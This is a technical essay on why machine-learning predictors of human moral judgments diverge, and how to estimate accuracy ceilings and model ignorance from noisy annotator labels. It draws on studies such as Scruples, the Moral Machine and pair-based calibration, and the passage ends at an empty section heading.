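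A researcher could offer "draw lots", "I can't decide" and "either choice would be acceptable" as separate answers, then ask again after a few weeks. People with a settled but noisy ranking should mostly choose the same patient again, and people who have changed their minds should switch patients once and then keep to the new choice. If the case is open, people who know all the facts and have had time to think should keep saying that either choice would be acceptable, and should not think that someone who chooses differently has made a mistake.

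## Why do models diverge most on the cases that divide people?

Models can disagree most about the cases that divide people even when nobody suspects that the concept involved is open. So if the five predictors disagree mainly about cases like the car, where people disagree too, that doesn't by itself show that their disagreement reflects something open in the concept. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports on eight models trained to name the emotion on a face, using the label that most annotators chose. The models disagreed with one another on about 54% of the photographs that divided the annotators, but only 19% of those on which the annotators were unanimous. For small photographs of animals and vehicles, the figures were about 22% and 7%.

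At least three mechanisms make models diverge where the vote is close to even, and none depends on why people are split. We should therefore expect models to diverge on these cases if the moral concept is open, but also if it is fully determinate and people are careless, badly informed or firmly opposed.

### Small errors near the threshold

Suppose two predictors estimate the share of people who would tell the car to swerve, and each outputs "yes" if its estimate is above 50%. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, so about two thirds of the estimates fall within five percentage points of the truth. If the true share is *p*, each predictor outputs "yes" with probability

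P(yes) = Φ((*p* − 0.5) / 0.05)

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. The two predictors give opposite verdicts with probability 2 × P(yes) × (1 − P(yes)).

When the true share is 0.52, it lies 0.4 standard deviations above the threshold. Each predictor outputs "yes" 66% of the time, and two predictors disagree 45% of the time. In an ensemble of five, the verdicts are split 87% of the time. When the true share is 0.70, it lies four standard deviations above the threshold, and two predictors disagree about once in 16,000 cases.

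The predictors are equally accurate whether the true share is 52% or 70%. Their estimates differ by an average of 5.6 percentage points in both cases, but rounding turns such a difference into opposite verdicts only near 50%. If better training reduces the standard deviation of their errors to 1 percentage point, opposite verdicts at 52% become a tenth as common (4%). At exactly 50%, they still occur half the time, however small the errors are.

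Errors that all the predictors share change which cases they diverge on, but do not cause the divergence. If every predictor tends to underestimate support for swerving by eight points, the ensemble will split most often on cases where 58% of people favor it. When 52% favor it, the predictors will usually agree on "no", although most people would say "yes".

A developer can avoid the threshold by comparing the estimated shares instead of the verdicts. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, measure disagreement in roughly this way, as the average squared difference between two models' numerical predictions. They prove that several standard training methods can bring this difference as close to zero as a developer likes, for example by combining more models. Their result for neural networks assumes that training finds nearly the best network of a given size,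 which ordinary training may not do. The proofs start from an identity:

average squared difference = 2 × (error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 × error of their average)

Here "error" means mean squared error, and the "average" is a third model that outputs the midpoint of the other two. If taking the midpoint hardly reduces the error, the two models must already give nearly the same outputs. This holds even when the errors are large, since two predictors that output 50% for every case agree perfectly without having learned anything. The result concerns typical cases of the kind the models were trained on, so they may still disagree about an unusual one.

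### Majority labels that could have gone the other way

Majority labels have a threshold of their own. According to Pandita and Welty (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, evaluations of AI systems often collect only three to five annotations per item. Suppose two developers each put the same case to a different panel of five people. The chance that a panel's majority says "yes" is

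P(majority "yes") = *p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)²

where the three terms are the chances of five, four and three people saying "yes". At a true share of 0.52 this comes to 54%, so the two panels reach opposite majorities about half the time. The table sets this beside the earlier calculation for two models with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| People who would say "yes" | Two models give opposite verdicts | Two panels of five give opposite majorities |
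|---|---|---|
| 52% | 45% | 50% |
| 60% | 4% | 43% |
| 70% | under 0.01% | 27% |
| 80% | under 0.01% | 11% |
| 90% | under 0.01% | 1.7% |

The panels disagree over a much wider range of cases because a five-person estimate of the vote share has a standard deviation of about 22 points. A developer would have to ask about 100 people to match the models' standard deviation of five points.

If the two developers train on their own panels' answers, their models will learn from conflicting labels. This does not directly explain the split among the five predictors, because they learned from one set of labels and an unlucky panel misleads them all in the same way. But if the training data contain many cases like the car, each with a vote share of 52%, about 54% of these cases will get the label "yes" and 46% will get "no", and nothing in the descriptions would let a model predict which. The labels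 then give the predictors little guidance on such cases, and small random differences in training can lead them to different verdicts.

By the panel formula, vote shares of 60, 70 and 80% produce a majority label of "yes" 68, 84 and 94% of the time. A model that learned these frequencies from many similar cases would exaggerate every majority, but it would still be less certain about the closer cases. So a model can learn something about human disagreement from majority labels alone. A soft label from five people also gives only a rough estimate of the vote share in any single case, but over many similar cases the soft labels average out to the true share.

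### More models that fit equally well

The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models that describe the same data about equally well. The name comes from a Japanese film with four conflicting accounts of a killing. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from credit scoring. Seven quite different methods predicted loan defaults with 70% to 74% accuracy, but they relied on different information. Scrambling a variable about revolving credit increased one model's loss by 23% and made no difference to another's.

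The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose training loss is within a small margin θ of the best. Apart from using training loss, it is close to the set F* that defines underspecification. Noisy labels might seem to leave the Rashomon set unchanged, because flipping, say, 20% of the labels at random should raise every model's error rate and keep the nearly best models nearly best.

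Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noise still enlarges the set, through its effect on the analyst's choice of model type. Noise makes a model's loss more variable. For example, flipping a fifth of the labels raises a predictor's error rate from 8% to about 25%, and the variance of its loss from 0.07 to 0.19. More variable losses make training performance a worse guide to performance on new data. The analyst notices this on held-out cases and switches to a simpler type of model. Among simpler models, a larger fraction are nearly as good as the best.

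Semenova and colleagues prove some of these steps and support others by experiment. They prove the increase in variance for several kinds of label noise. They also prove that good models make up a larger fraction of shallow decision trees than of deep ones, if the data consist of yes-or-no features and two further assumptions hold. For ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large weights, they prove directly that noise in the inputs, rather than the labels, increases the fraction of good models.

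They also study how much good models differ from one another. Their measure, pattern diversity, lists the distinct sets of verdicts that good models give on the training cases and averages the proportion of cases on which two such sets differ. They prove that it cannot exceed

2(*L* + θ)(1 − *L* − θ) + 2θ

where *L* is the error rate of the best model. With a margin of one percentage point, the ceiling is 18% when the best model is wrong 8% of the time and 40% when it is wrong 25% of the time. Label noise raises this ceiling, but a higher ceiling does not guarantee that the models differ more. The evidence that they do comes from experiments on 12 datasets, in which the researchers flipped up to a quarter of the labels and then listed all the good decision trees of limited depth. The number of good trees rose on average, and so did pattern diversity for all but two of the datasets, where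 it stayed about the same.

The number of good models depends on more than noise. Rudin and colleagues point out that images of handwritten digits contain little noise, yet almost any method classifies them well because the digits look so different. A complicated rule without noise can leave very few good models. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) attributes the Rashomon effect to noise but counts image recognition and language among the problems without noise, since a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. Moral prediction does not fit this division neatly, because its input is language but different people can label the same description differently. None of the proofs covers large neural networks, so applying them to moral predictors is an extrapolation.

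A second gap is that these results are about whole datasets, while our question is why models diverge on particular cases. A short calculation connects the two. Take the predictor that matched 460 of 500 labels (92%), and suppose that 50 of the test cases have a vote share of 52% and labels from panels of five. The predictor outputs the more popular verdict on all 50 and matches about 27 of their labels. A second predictor that gives the opposite verdict on those 50 cases, but is otherwise identical, matches about 23 of them, for a total of about 456, or 91%. A third that instead reverses the verdict on 50 cases with a vote share of 90% would lose about 49 matches and score about 82%. A developer who treats a difference of one point as negligible will keep the second predictor and reject the third, so the models that remain will mostly differ on hard cases.

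Whether contested cases leave more good models to choose from also depends on how the developer defines a good model. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025) compare versions of a dataset that differ in only a few examples and apply the same fixed loss threshold to each. Harder examples then shrink the set of good models, because fewer models can meet the threshold. They prove this for two versions that differ in a single example, under assumptions about which example is harder, and find the same trend in experiments with larger changes. Their result is compatible with that of Semenova and colleagues, who set the threshold relative to the best achievable loss. A developer who requires 92% accuracy may find few good models for contested cases, while one who accepts any model within a percentage point of the best may find more. More good models don't always mean more conflicting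 predictions, either. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, a 2026 study of random factors in training, the factors that produced the most good models on tabular data did not necessarily produce the most conflict.

### Moral foundations and human values

*Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) tested how closely models' uncertainty follows human disagreement about moral text. It used tweets and Reddit posts that annotators had labelled for moral foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and arguments labelled for human values, such as being honest or polite. Most texts had three to five annotators. When one tweet called for "humility and compassion" in a leader, two annotators labelled it as care and one as fairness. The annotators were identifying the moral concern in a text, not judging whether an act was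 wrong.

Falk and Lapesa trained one set of models on majority labels, which can hide disagreement among annotators. On 2,216 of the 33,684 tweets, no label had the support of half the annotators, so they labelled those tweets "non-moral" for training. Of the 17,457 Reddit posts, 2,851 had no clear majority, and they labelled these "thin morality", a category for weak moral signals. A model trained on these labels cannot distinguish a post that divided its annotators from one they all found weakly moral.

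The models trained on these labels formed an ensemble of five copies of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with different random starting weights. For each text and each label, Falk and Lapesa averaged the five predicted probabilities and calculated the entropy of the average. For a probability *q*, this is

H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

Entropy is 0 when *q* is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 when *q* is one half. They measured human disagreement with the same formula, using the share of annotators who chose the label in place of *q*, and averaged over all the labels for a text. Then they checked whether the texts with the most uncertain predictions also divided people most.

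The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched exactly, was 0.16 for the arguments about values, 0.29 for the Reddit posts and 0.51 for the tweets. As the panel formula suggests, models trained on majority labels learn something about where people disagree, though not much from the arguments. The correlations are weak partly because the human measure of disagreement is noisy. Three annotators will be unanimous a quarter of the time even on a text that divides the population evenly.

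A single RoBERTa model trained on soft labels did better, with correlations of 0.25, 0.41 and 0.54. The gain on tweets was smaller than the reported spread in the ensemble's results, but the other two gains were clearer. On the Reddit posts, however, the soft-label model's predictions often remained uncertain when the annotators agreed.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) found similar gains on other kinds of data in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. With soft labels, the correlation between model and human entropy rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, and from 0.35 to 0.49 on ambiguous photographs. Accuracy was at least as good as with majority labels. Soft labels may also make separate training runs more alike. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) report in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*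 that human soft labels led to more stable convergence across runs on digit images.

The correlations that Falk and Lapesa report measure divergence only indirectly, because the entropy of an average mixes disagreement between models with each model's own uncertainty. If all five models give a label a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the entropy is 1. If the five probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the average and the entropy are the same, although these models disagree sharply. The soft-label model was a single model, so its uncertainty could not include disagreement with other copies.

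*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, a 2026 study of facial expressions, separated the models' own uncertainty from the disagreement between them in an ensemble trained on majority labels. Human disagreement had a correlation of 0.66 with the first and 0.59 with the second. Both rise on hard cases, as the three mechanisms predict, so disagreement between models does not reflect ignorance alone.

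Disagreement between models can also be a poor sign of disagreement between people. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) used the same collection of arguments about values as Falk and Lapesa. It trained models to predict the labels of each of four annotators, then counted an argument as contested if the predicted labels differed. This method scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on F1, which rewards finding contested arguments and avoiding false alarms, while random guessing scored 0.51. Models trained to predict disagreement directly scored between 0.65 and 0.80, though part of that gap may come from extra examples generated to balance the data for those models only. Still, a developer who wants to know which cases divide people should train on disagreement itself, or ask people, before inferring it from conflicts between models.

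### Comparing estimates with a survey

A developer can distinguish four patterns by comparing the vote shares estimated by several predictors with the share measured in a survey. If the survey has only a hundred respondents, a five-point difference between the models and the survey is well within the margin of error.

Agreement between models needs checking too, because they may have learned the same mistake. On the moral labels that Machidon and colleagues collected, the strongest language models agreed with one another even more closely than the human annotators did. All eight models that Singh and Pakrashi trained gave the same label to nearly half of the faces that divided annotators, and to more than three quarters of the animals and vehicles that did. The figure for animals and vehicles is less worrying than it sounds, because a single dissenter among roughly fifty annotators was enough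 to count one as divided. Eight models can also output the same label while each correctly estimates that only 60% of people would choose it, so the table compares estimated shares rather than labels.

| Models' estimated vote shares | People | What the pattern indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | If the estimates match the survey, the models have learned a clear case. If they don't, the models share a mistake. |
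| Diverge | Agree | Training has not fixed a verdict that people share. Examples of the right kind should bring the estimates together. |
| Agree | Split | If the estimates match the survey, the models have learned the division, and any opposite verdicts come from rounding. Only further questions to people can show whether they are erratic, opposed or facing an open concept. If every model predicts near-unanimity, majority labels may have hidden the split. |
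| Diverge | Split | The models have not learned the vote share, and people disagree as well. Better data can correct the estimates but will not make people agree. |

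## How well could a perfect predictor do?

Even a predictor with the exact vote share for every case would get many individual answers wrong. If 70% of people say "yes" to a case, the best guess about the next person is "yes", and that guess is wrong 30% of the time. Accuracy therefore has a ceiling, and developers should compare a model's score with that ceiling instead of with 100% to see how much the model has failed to learn.

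Take three cases on which 95%, 70% and 50% of people say "yes". For a case with vote share *p*, the best possible accuracy is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, so the ceiling for the three cases is

(0.95 + 0.70 + 0.50) / 3 ≈ 0.72

If a predictor knows only the case and is tested on the answers of randomly chosen people, it cannot score above 72% on these cases, no matter how much it is trained.

People who predicted others' verdicts by giving their own would be right 66% of the time on average, compared with 72% for a perfect predictor. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 91%, 58% and 50% for the three cases. The rate at which annotators agree is therefore not an upper limit for models. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) makes the same point, based on earlier simulations. A model that predicts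 people better than they predict one another may just be better at identifying the majority view.

The ceiling also depends on what the test counts as correct. If it uses majority labels from panels of five, the perfect predictor matches about 78% of them, because a panel's majority is easier to predict than one person's answer. The five predictors in the car example scored 92%. They had almost no room to improve if the ceiling on their test was 93%, but if it was 99%, a better predictor could have avoided most of their errors.

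### Estimating the ceiling from a few labels

Developers rarely know the true vote shares, and using the shares among their annotators instead makes the ceiling look too high. Suppose three people judge a case that divides the population evenly. They will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the larger side will have 75% of the labels on average. The table gives the ceiling a developer would calculate this way, on average, for each of the same three cases.

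| Labels per case | 95% say "yes" | 70% say "yes" | 50% say "yes" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 75% | 69% | 79% |
| 100 | 95% | 70% | 54% | 73% |
| True ceiling | 95% | 70% | 50% | 72% |

Nearly all of the excess comes from the close cases. This fits *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), which shows that the bias shrinks as the number of labels per case grows, at a rate that depends on how clearly the two classes separate.

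*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) introduced a correction for moral judgments. Its dataset, which Delphi's developers drew on, has two parts. The first contains 32,766 forum anecdotes with 626,714 verdicts on who was in the wrong. Commenters could blame the anecdote's author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. The median anecdote has only eight verdicts. The second part contains 10,000 pairs of actions, each judged by at least five crowdworkers.

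Their estimator, called BEST, uses the whole collection to interpret the few labels on each case. It first estimates how vote shares vary across the collection, by finding the Dirichlet distribution (a standard family of distributions over proportions) that makes all the observed labels most probable. It then combines that distribution with the labels on a particular case. With two possible answers, the combined estimate is

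estimated share = (*a* + "yes" labels) / (*a* + *b* + all labels)

where *a* and *b* come from the first step and work like extra votes for "yes" and "no". Suppose all five annotators say "yes". In a collection full of divided cases, *a* and *b* might both be 2, and the estimate is 7/9, or 78%. If most cases are nearly unanimous, *a* and *b* might both be 0.5, and the same five labels give 5.5/6, or 92%.

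These estimates are still uncertain, so the last step is to draw plausible vote shares for every case, work out what a perfect predictor would predict if they were correct, and score those predictions against the actual labels. The BEST score is the average score over 2,000 to 10,000 such draws. The method works for most performance measures, not just accuracy.

Lourie and colleagues checked the method on simulated data with a known ceiling. When the data imitated the anecdotes, the estimated accuracy was off by 0.1%. With only three labels per case, the error rose to 1.1%, and to 3.1% for macro F1, a stricter measure. The error in accuracy stayed at 1.1% or less when the vote shares came from a mixture of distributions that the method does not assume.

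The simulations varied the number of labels and the spread of vote shares, but the method also assumes that people judge independently and that the number of labels is unrelated to their verdicts. Both assumptions are doubtful on a forum. Members can read earlier comments before they vote, and some anecdotes have thousands more verdicts than others. If members tend to follow earlier comments, the verdicts will be more unanimous than their separate opinions. The text of an anecdote doesn't show who commented first, so the estimated ceiling would then be higher than any predictor could reach from the text alone.

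Different estimators can also give very different ceilings when labels are scarce. Inoshita compared several on online comments labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 annotators each. With seven categories, the lowest possible error rate was 26% by one method and 39% by another. Across all the estimates, the estimated share of one classifier's errors that no model could have avoided ranged from 38% to 103%. The last figure is impossible because it implies that the classifier made fewer errors than the minimum. Inoshita concludes only that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable. Some of the disagreement between annotators came from carelessness, and allowing for that lowered the smallest estimate of the minimum error rate from 26% to 20%.

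### How close have models come?

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi reported their results as macro F1, which scores how well a predictor identifies each possible verdict and averages the scores, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The best models they tested were versions of RoBERTa.

| | Anecdotes | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2020 | 0.305 | 0.783 |
| People | 0.490 | 0.804 |
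| BEST ceiling | 0.707 | 0.846 |

On the pairs, the model fell 0.217 short of a perfect score, but most of that shortfall, 0.154, came from human disagreement and was unavoidable for any predictor. On the anecdotes, it fell 0.40 short of the best achievable score, which is too large a gap for the kind of estimation error found in the simulations to explain. The remaining gap of 0.06 on the pairs is less certain to be real. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the models had more trouble following complicated stories than learning basic ethical judgments. An anecdote averages about 400 words and punctuation marks, and its author often does several things and offers excuses for them, while each action in a pair is described in a phrase.

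Delphi did no better on the pairs a year later. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) reports that it chose the annotators' preferred action 77.8% of the time. GPT-3 scored between 52.6% and 55.0%, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 51.8%. Accuracy and macro F1 are close when two answers are about equally common, as they are here, so Delphi was probably still several points below the ceiling.

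Later general-purpose models have done better on the anecdotes, but it is hard to say by how much. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on the anecdotes, using the same five verdicts and ten ways of wording the request. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 65.6% accuracy, when the prompt included five solved examples and asked for brief reasoning. The best results for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 were between 59% and 60%. The wording mattered a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 35% right when given neither examples nor a request for reasoning.

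Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy of 65.6% may be no better than that of a predictor that always blames the other person. In 2020, such a predictor scored 0.161 on macro F1, which averages the scores for the five verdicts. It gets zero for the four verdicts it never gives, so its score for the fifth must be about 0.80, which means it was right about 67% of the time. If the later test had a similar mix of verdicts, this predictor would have matched Claude Sonnet 4.

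Accuracy doesn't show what the model had learned about the rarer verdicts. Thomas and colleagues also report a weighted F1, which weights each verdict by how common it is. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68, while always predicting blame would score about 0.54. Neither score can be compared with the BEST ceiling of 0.707, which weights every verdict equally. The prompts also gave the four models at most a few examples from the forum, while the 2020 models had trained on nearly 28,000 anecdotes.

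### Fifteen million Moral Machine decisions

The Moral Machine's data allow a closer comparison because they include millions of decisions about simple, fully specified dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The 42 inputs to their neural network described the characters on each side, the car's position and the crossing signal. The network correctly predicted 76.8% of decisions on dilemmas it had not seen in training.

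Simpler theories came surprisingly close to the network's 76.8%. One that only added up the values of the characters on each side got 71.9% right. Adding penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally raised this to 75.6%. The researchers then revised the theory four times, each time looking for dilemmas where it differed most from the network, until it matched the network's score. Although the two models were very different, their matching scores are only weak evidence that they had learned everything there was to learn, because the researchers had revised the theory to agree with the network.

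For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues calculated an "empirical upper bound" of 80.4% by taking the most common answer to each dilemma and counting how often people had given it. As they point out, this calculation uses the same answers it is scored on, whereas the models had to predict answers to new dilemmas. If only one person judged a dilemma, the bound for that dilemma is 100%, even if a larger group would have split evenly. Many dilemmas probably had only a few respondents, since the website could generate far more dilemmas than its visitors could answer. The bound is therefore too high, for the same reason as the ceilings in the table of labels per case.

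The network's accuracy of 76.8% is a lower bound on the ceiling, because a predictor can beat the ceiling on new cases only by luck, and luck has little effect over roughly three million test decisions. The ceiling for a predictor given only the dilemma should therefore lie between 76.8% and 80.4%. At most 3.6 percentage points of the network's 23.2% error rate were avoidable, and the rest came from differences between people or inconsistency in one person's answers.

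### When the model is closer than the data

A model can also be a better guide to human judgment than the recorded answers. The clearest example is the earlier dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 respondents appeared to let a car kill four people to spare a dog and three cats. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 other dilemmas with the same kinds of people in the car's path, as many animals on the other side, all of them dogs or cats, and no crossing signal. In these, between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the people. The network's estimate for the first dilemma was 16.8%, well within that range.

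The sample is too large for sampling error to explain the discrepancy. With 649 independent answers, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, and the survey should have been more reliable than the network. A recording fault or a large number of joke answers seems likelier. Yet the upper bound counts about 645 of these answers as correct predictions, while a predictor that followed the general pattern would get only four right.

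In another dilemma, the data showed the right majority but probably got its size wrong. An old woman and a pregnant woman were crossing illegally, and the car could swerve and hit a dog and a cat that were crossing legally instead. Of 924 respondents, 5.1% chose to kill the women, while the network predicted 25.8%. In 12 similar dilemmas, the corresponding share ranged from 14.7% to 35.8%.

The researchers also worked out when to trust a model over the data. If the network's errors are unrelated to those of the theory under test, the network is the better standard for finding the theory's mistakes when

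average of (network's estimate − true value)² < variance of the noise in the data

They confirmed this with artificial data drawn from a known curve, where the network became the better guide once it had enough examples. Nobody knows the true values for moral judgments, so they treated the network as good enough once it predicted decisions better than their theory did.

This reasoning is risky for hard cases. A network corrects odd results by predicting similar judgments for similar cases, but people sometimes judge a case differently because of a detail that the similar cases lack. A real exception and a recording fault can look the same in the data. The safest way to tell them apart is to ask new respondents about the case. If most of them save the four people, the 99.4% figure came from a recording fault.

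### What the predictor knows about the respondent

All these ceilings apply to a predictor that is given the case but no information about the person answering. Inoshita similarly argues that the minimum error for emotion labels depends on who the annotators are, what instructions and context they have, and which labels they can choose from. Changing any of these changes how much variation looks irreducible.

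In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study, respondents split 52.9% to 47.1% on one pair of patients, so a predictor that knew only the case could be right at most 53% of the time on that pair. But most of this apparent noise was stable disagreement between people. Individuals departed from their usual answer only 13.6% of the time on average, so a predictor that also knew each person's usual answer would have been right about 86% of the time. That figure is slightly too high because the researchers identified the usual answers from the same responses.

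Facts about respondents improve accuracy only if they make a different answer the better guess for some of them. Suppose 70% of respondents say "yes" to a case, and half of all respondents drive. If 90% of drivers and 50% of non-drivers say "yes", knowing who drives gives a more exact vote share for each group, but "yes" is still as good a guess as any for both, so the ceiling stays at 70%. If the figures are 98% and 42%, the best guess for non-drivers becomes "no", and the ceiling rises to 78%. This may limit what the Moral Machine's survey of its visitors could add, since every subgroup leaned the same way on average, though to different degrees.

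*Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) analyses 126,716 verdicts from the forum that supplied Scruples' anecdotes, given by 18,111 commenters whose age and gender the researchers could identify. As the title indicates, bias between groups helps predict the verdicts. A predictor given only the story would have to treat any such pattern as chance.

The same study reduces the forum's five verdicts to two, according to whether the poster is to blame, and leaves out requests for more information. A commenter who blames only the other person and one who blames nobody then count as agreeing, although they chose different verdicts. Merging verdicts this way can raise the ceiling even if the commenters' judgments stay the same.

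A person's departures from their own usual answer may be partly predictable. In the kidney study, people took longer on average to give these answers than to give their usual answer about the same pair of patients. A predictor given the response time could at least identify which answers were more likely to be departures.

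## Can a model's ignorance be measured apart from human variation?

Developers usually estimate what a model has failed to learn by training several models and seeing how much their predictions differ. The standard formula, as Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, states it, divides an ensemble's total uncertainty in two:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement between the models

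The average entropy estimates human variation (aleatoric uncertainty), and the disagreement, called mutual information, estimates the models' ignorance (epistemic uncertainty).

When five models all output 0.5, each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. The average prediction is also 0.5 and has the same entropy, so none of the uncertainty is attributed to disagreement between the models. Outputs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 also average 0.5, but the average entropy of the five predictions is only (4 × 0.47 + 1) / 5 = 0.58 bits, so the remaining 0.42 bits are attributed to disagreement. A developer would conclude that people are evenly divided in the first example and that much of the uncertainty in the second comes from the models.

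The conclusion about the first example may be wrong. Suppose 95% of people would tell the car with failed brakes to swerve, but all five models output 0.5. The formula attributes all the uncertainty to human variation and puts it at 1, although the entropy of a 95% vote share is only 0.29. If people are evenly split and all five models output 0.95, the formula puts human variation at 0.29 when it is 1. In both cases it puts the models' ignorance at zero, because it uses only their outputs and so cannot detect an error they all share.

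Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that this problem affects all the common methods. A model's expected error has three parts: noise in the data, bias (the distance between the truth and the average prediction over many training runs) and variance (the scatter of the runs around that average). Ensembles measure at most the variance, and the bias gets counted as noise. In one demonstration, an ensemble of networks was trained on a curve that oscillates rapidly in a region with almost no noise. The networks all smoothed over the oscillations, so the ensemble's estimate of noise there was high and its estimate of ignorance was low.

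Ensembles can also miss part of the variance. If the models differ only in their random starting weights, comparing them shows how much those weights affect the predictions, but not how much the choice of annotators does.

Researchers also disagree about what ignorance means. Suppose a learner has eliminated every rule except the harm rule and the promise rule, which imply opposite verdicts on a new case. The learner's ignorance is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining rules, but close to its minimum if it means the number of rules still possible. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes this conflict between definitions. Disagreement is the more useful measure for someone who wants a prediction about this case.

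Hoarau proposes a way to check an ensemble against people's answers. The developer groups all the cases for which the ensemble gives the same set of predictions, then compares the share of "yes" answers in the group with the average prediction. In experiments, methods with similar predictive performance did very differently on this check. An ensemble that outputs 0.5 wherever 95% of people say "yes" would fail. But an ensemble could also output 0.5 for a group of cases where 90% of people say "yes" to half the cases and 10% say "yes" to the other half. It would pass because half of all the answers are "yes", even though every prediction is off by 40 points.

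### Two answers to each case

If a developer has only one answer per case, they cannot tell that mixed group from one in which every case has a 50% vote share, however many cases there are. A second answer to each case shows the difference. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) based a training method on this idea in *Experts Don't Cheat*.

Suppose that in a set of stories, a woman breaks her promise to water a neighbor's plants. In half of them, she warns the neighbor early enough for the neighbor to find someone else. 90% of people call her act wrong if she gave no warning, and 10% do if she gave one. A predictor that has not learned to use the warning cannot tell the two kinds of story apart, so it predicts the average, 0.5, for all of them. The table shows what happens if two people judge each story.

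| Two people's answers | Half the stories at 90%, half at 10% | Every story at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both "wrong" | 41% | 25% |
| One of each | 18% | 50% |
| Both "fine" | 41% | 25% |

The 41% is the average of 0.9² and 0.1². If the two answers were unrelated, both people would say "wrong" 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. The difference is the covariance of the answers:

covariance = P(both "wrong") − P("wrong")² = 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16

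When every story has a vote share of 50%, the covariance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

The two people do not influence each other, so their answers are correlated only for a predictor that cannot tell the stories apart. For that predictor, the first answer is a clue to which kind of story it is. The covariance of the two answers equals the variance of the vote shares within the group. Here each share is 0.4 away from the prediction, so the covariance is 0.4² = 0.16. The total variance of a single answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so 0.16 comes from the model's ignorance and the remaining 0.09 from human variation.

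A developer trains a model to predict both answers to each case. The model can then estimate its own ignorance about a new case without any human answers. The developer first gets the model's probability for "wrong", then enters "wrong" as if one person had already given that answer and gets the probability that a second person agrees. In the example, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, and the estimate of ignorance is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. Johnson and colleagues compare this to letting a student look at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know.

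The estimate is provably right on average if the model is calibrated on pairs, meaning that its probabilities for pairs of answers match the real frequencies among the cases it treats alike. For at least 95% of cases, the gap between the prediction and the vote share is less than √(estimate / 0.05). This limit is about 4.5 percentage points for an estimate of 0.0001, but for an estimate of 0.16 it is wider than the whole scale and guarantees nothing.

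A developer can also check an existing predictor with two answers to each case. Counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the developer subtracts the prediction from each answer and multiplies the two differences. Over many cases, the average product estimates the mean squared gap between the predictions and the shares of "yes" votes. Johnson and colleagues use these products to correct the uncertainty estimates of models that are not perfectly calibrated.

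This check detects the shared error that the ensemble formula missed. If 95% of people say "yes" and the prediction is 0.5, two people agree 90.5% of the time. The product is 0.25 when they agree and −0.25 when they don't, so it averages about 0.20, the square of the true gap of 0.45. Large errors take few pairs to detect. For predictions near 0.5, a typical gap of 20 points produces an average product of 0.04, and about 150 pairs bring the margin of error down to that size. A gap of five points requires about 38,000 pairs.

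Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The best pair-trained model estimated its mean squared error at 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks, which named the objects just as accurately, estimated its error at 0.014, but the actual error was 0.053. The researchers then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each picture. The ensemble's error almost tripled, to 0.148, while its estimate stayed at 0.014. The pair-trained model estimated 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150. A second pair-trained model, with a more ordinary design, estimated its error less accurately than the first but still much more accurately than the ensemble.

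In another test, a model learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts, who always knew which patch of ice was dangerous. The model could see the patch only half the time. Each pair of demonstrations avoided the same patch, so one path helped predict the other, and the researchers could use the model's estimates to reject every path across the ice when the patch was hidden. Similarly, if annotators judged a video and the predictor received only a written summary, the method would count the missing details as ignorance. This would be correct, but training the predictor on more summaries would not help.

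### When two answers are not enough

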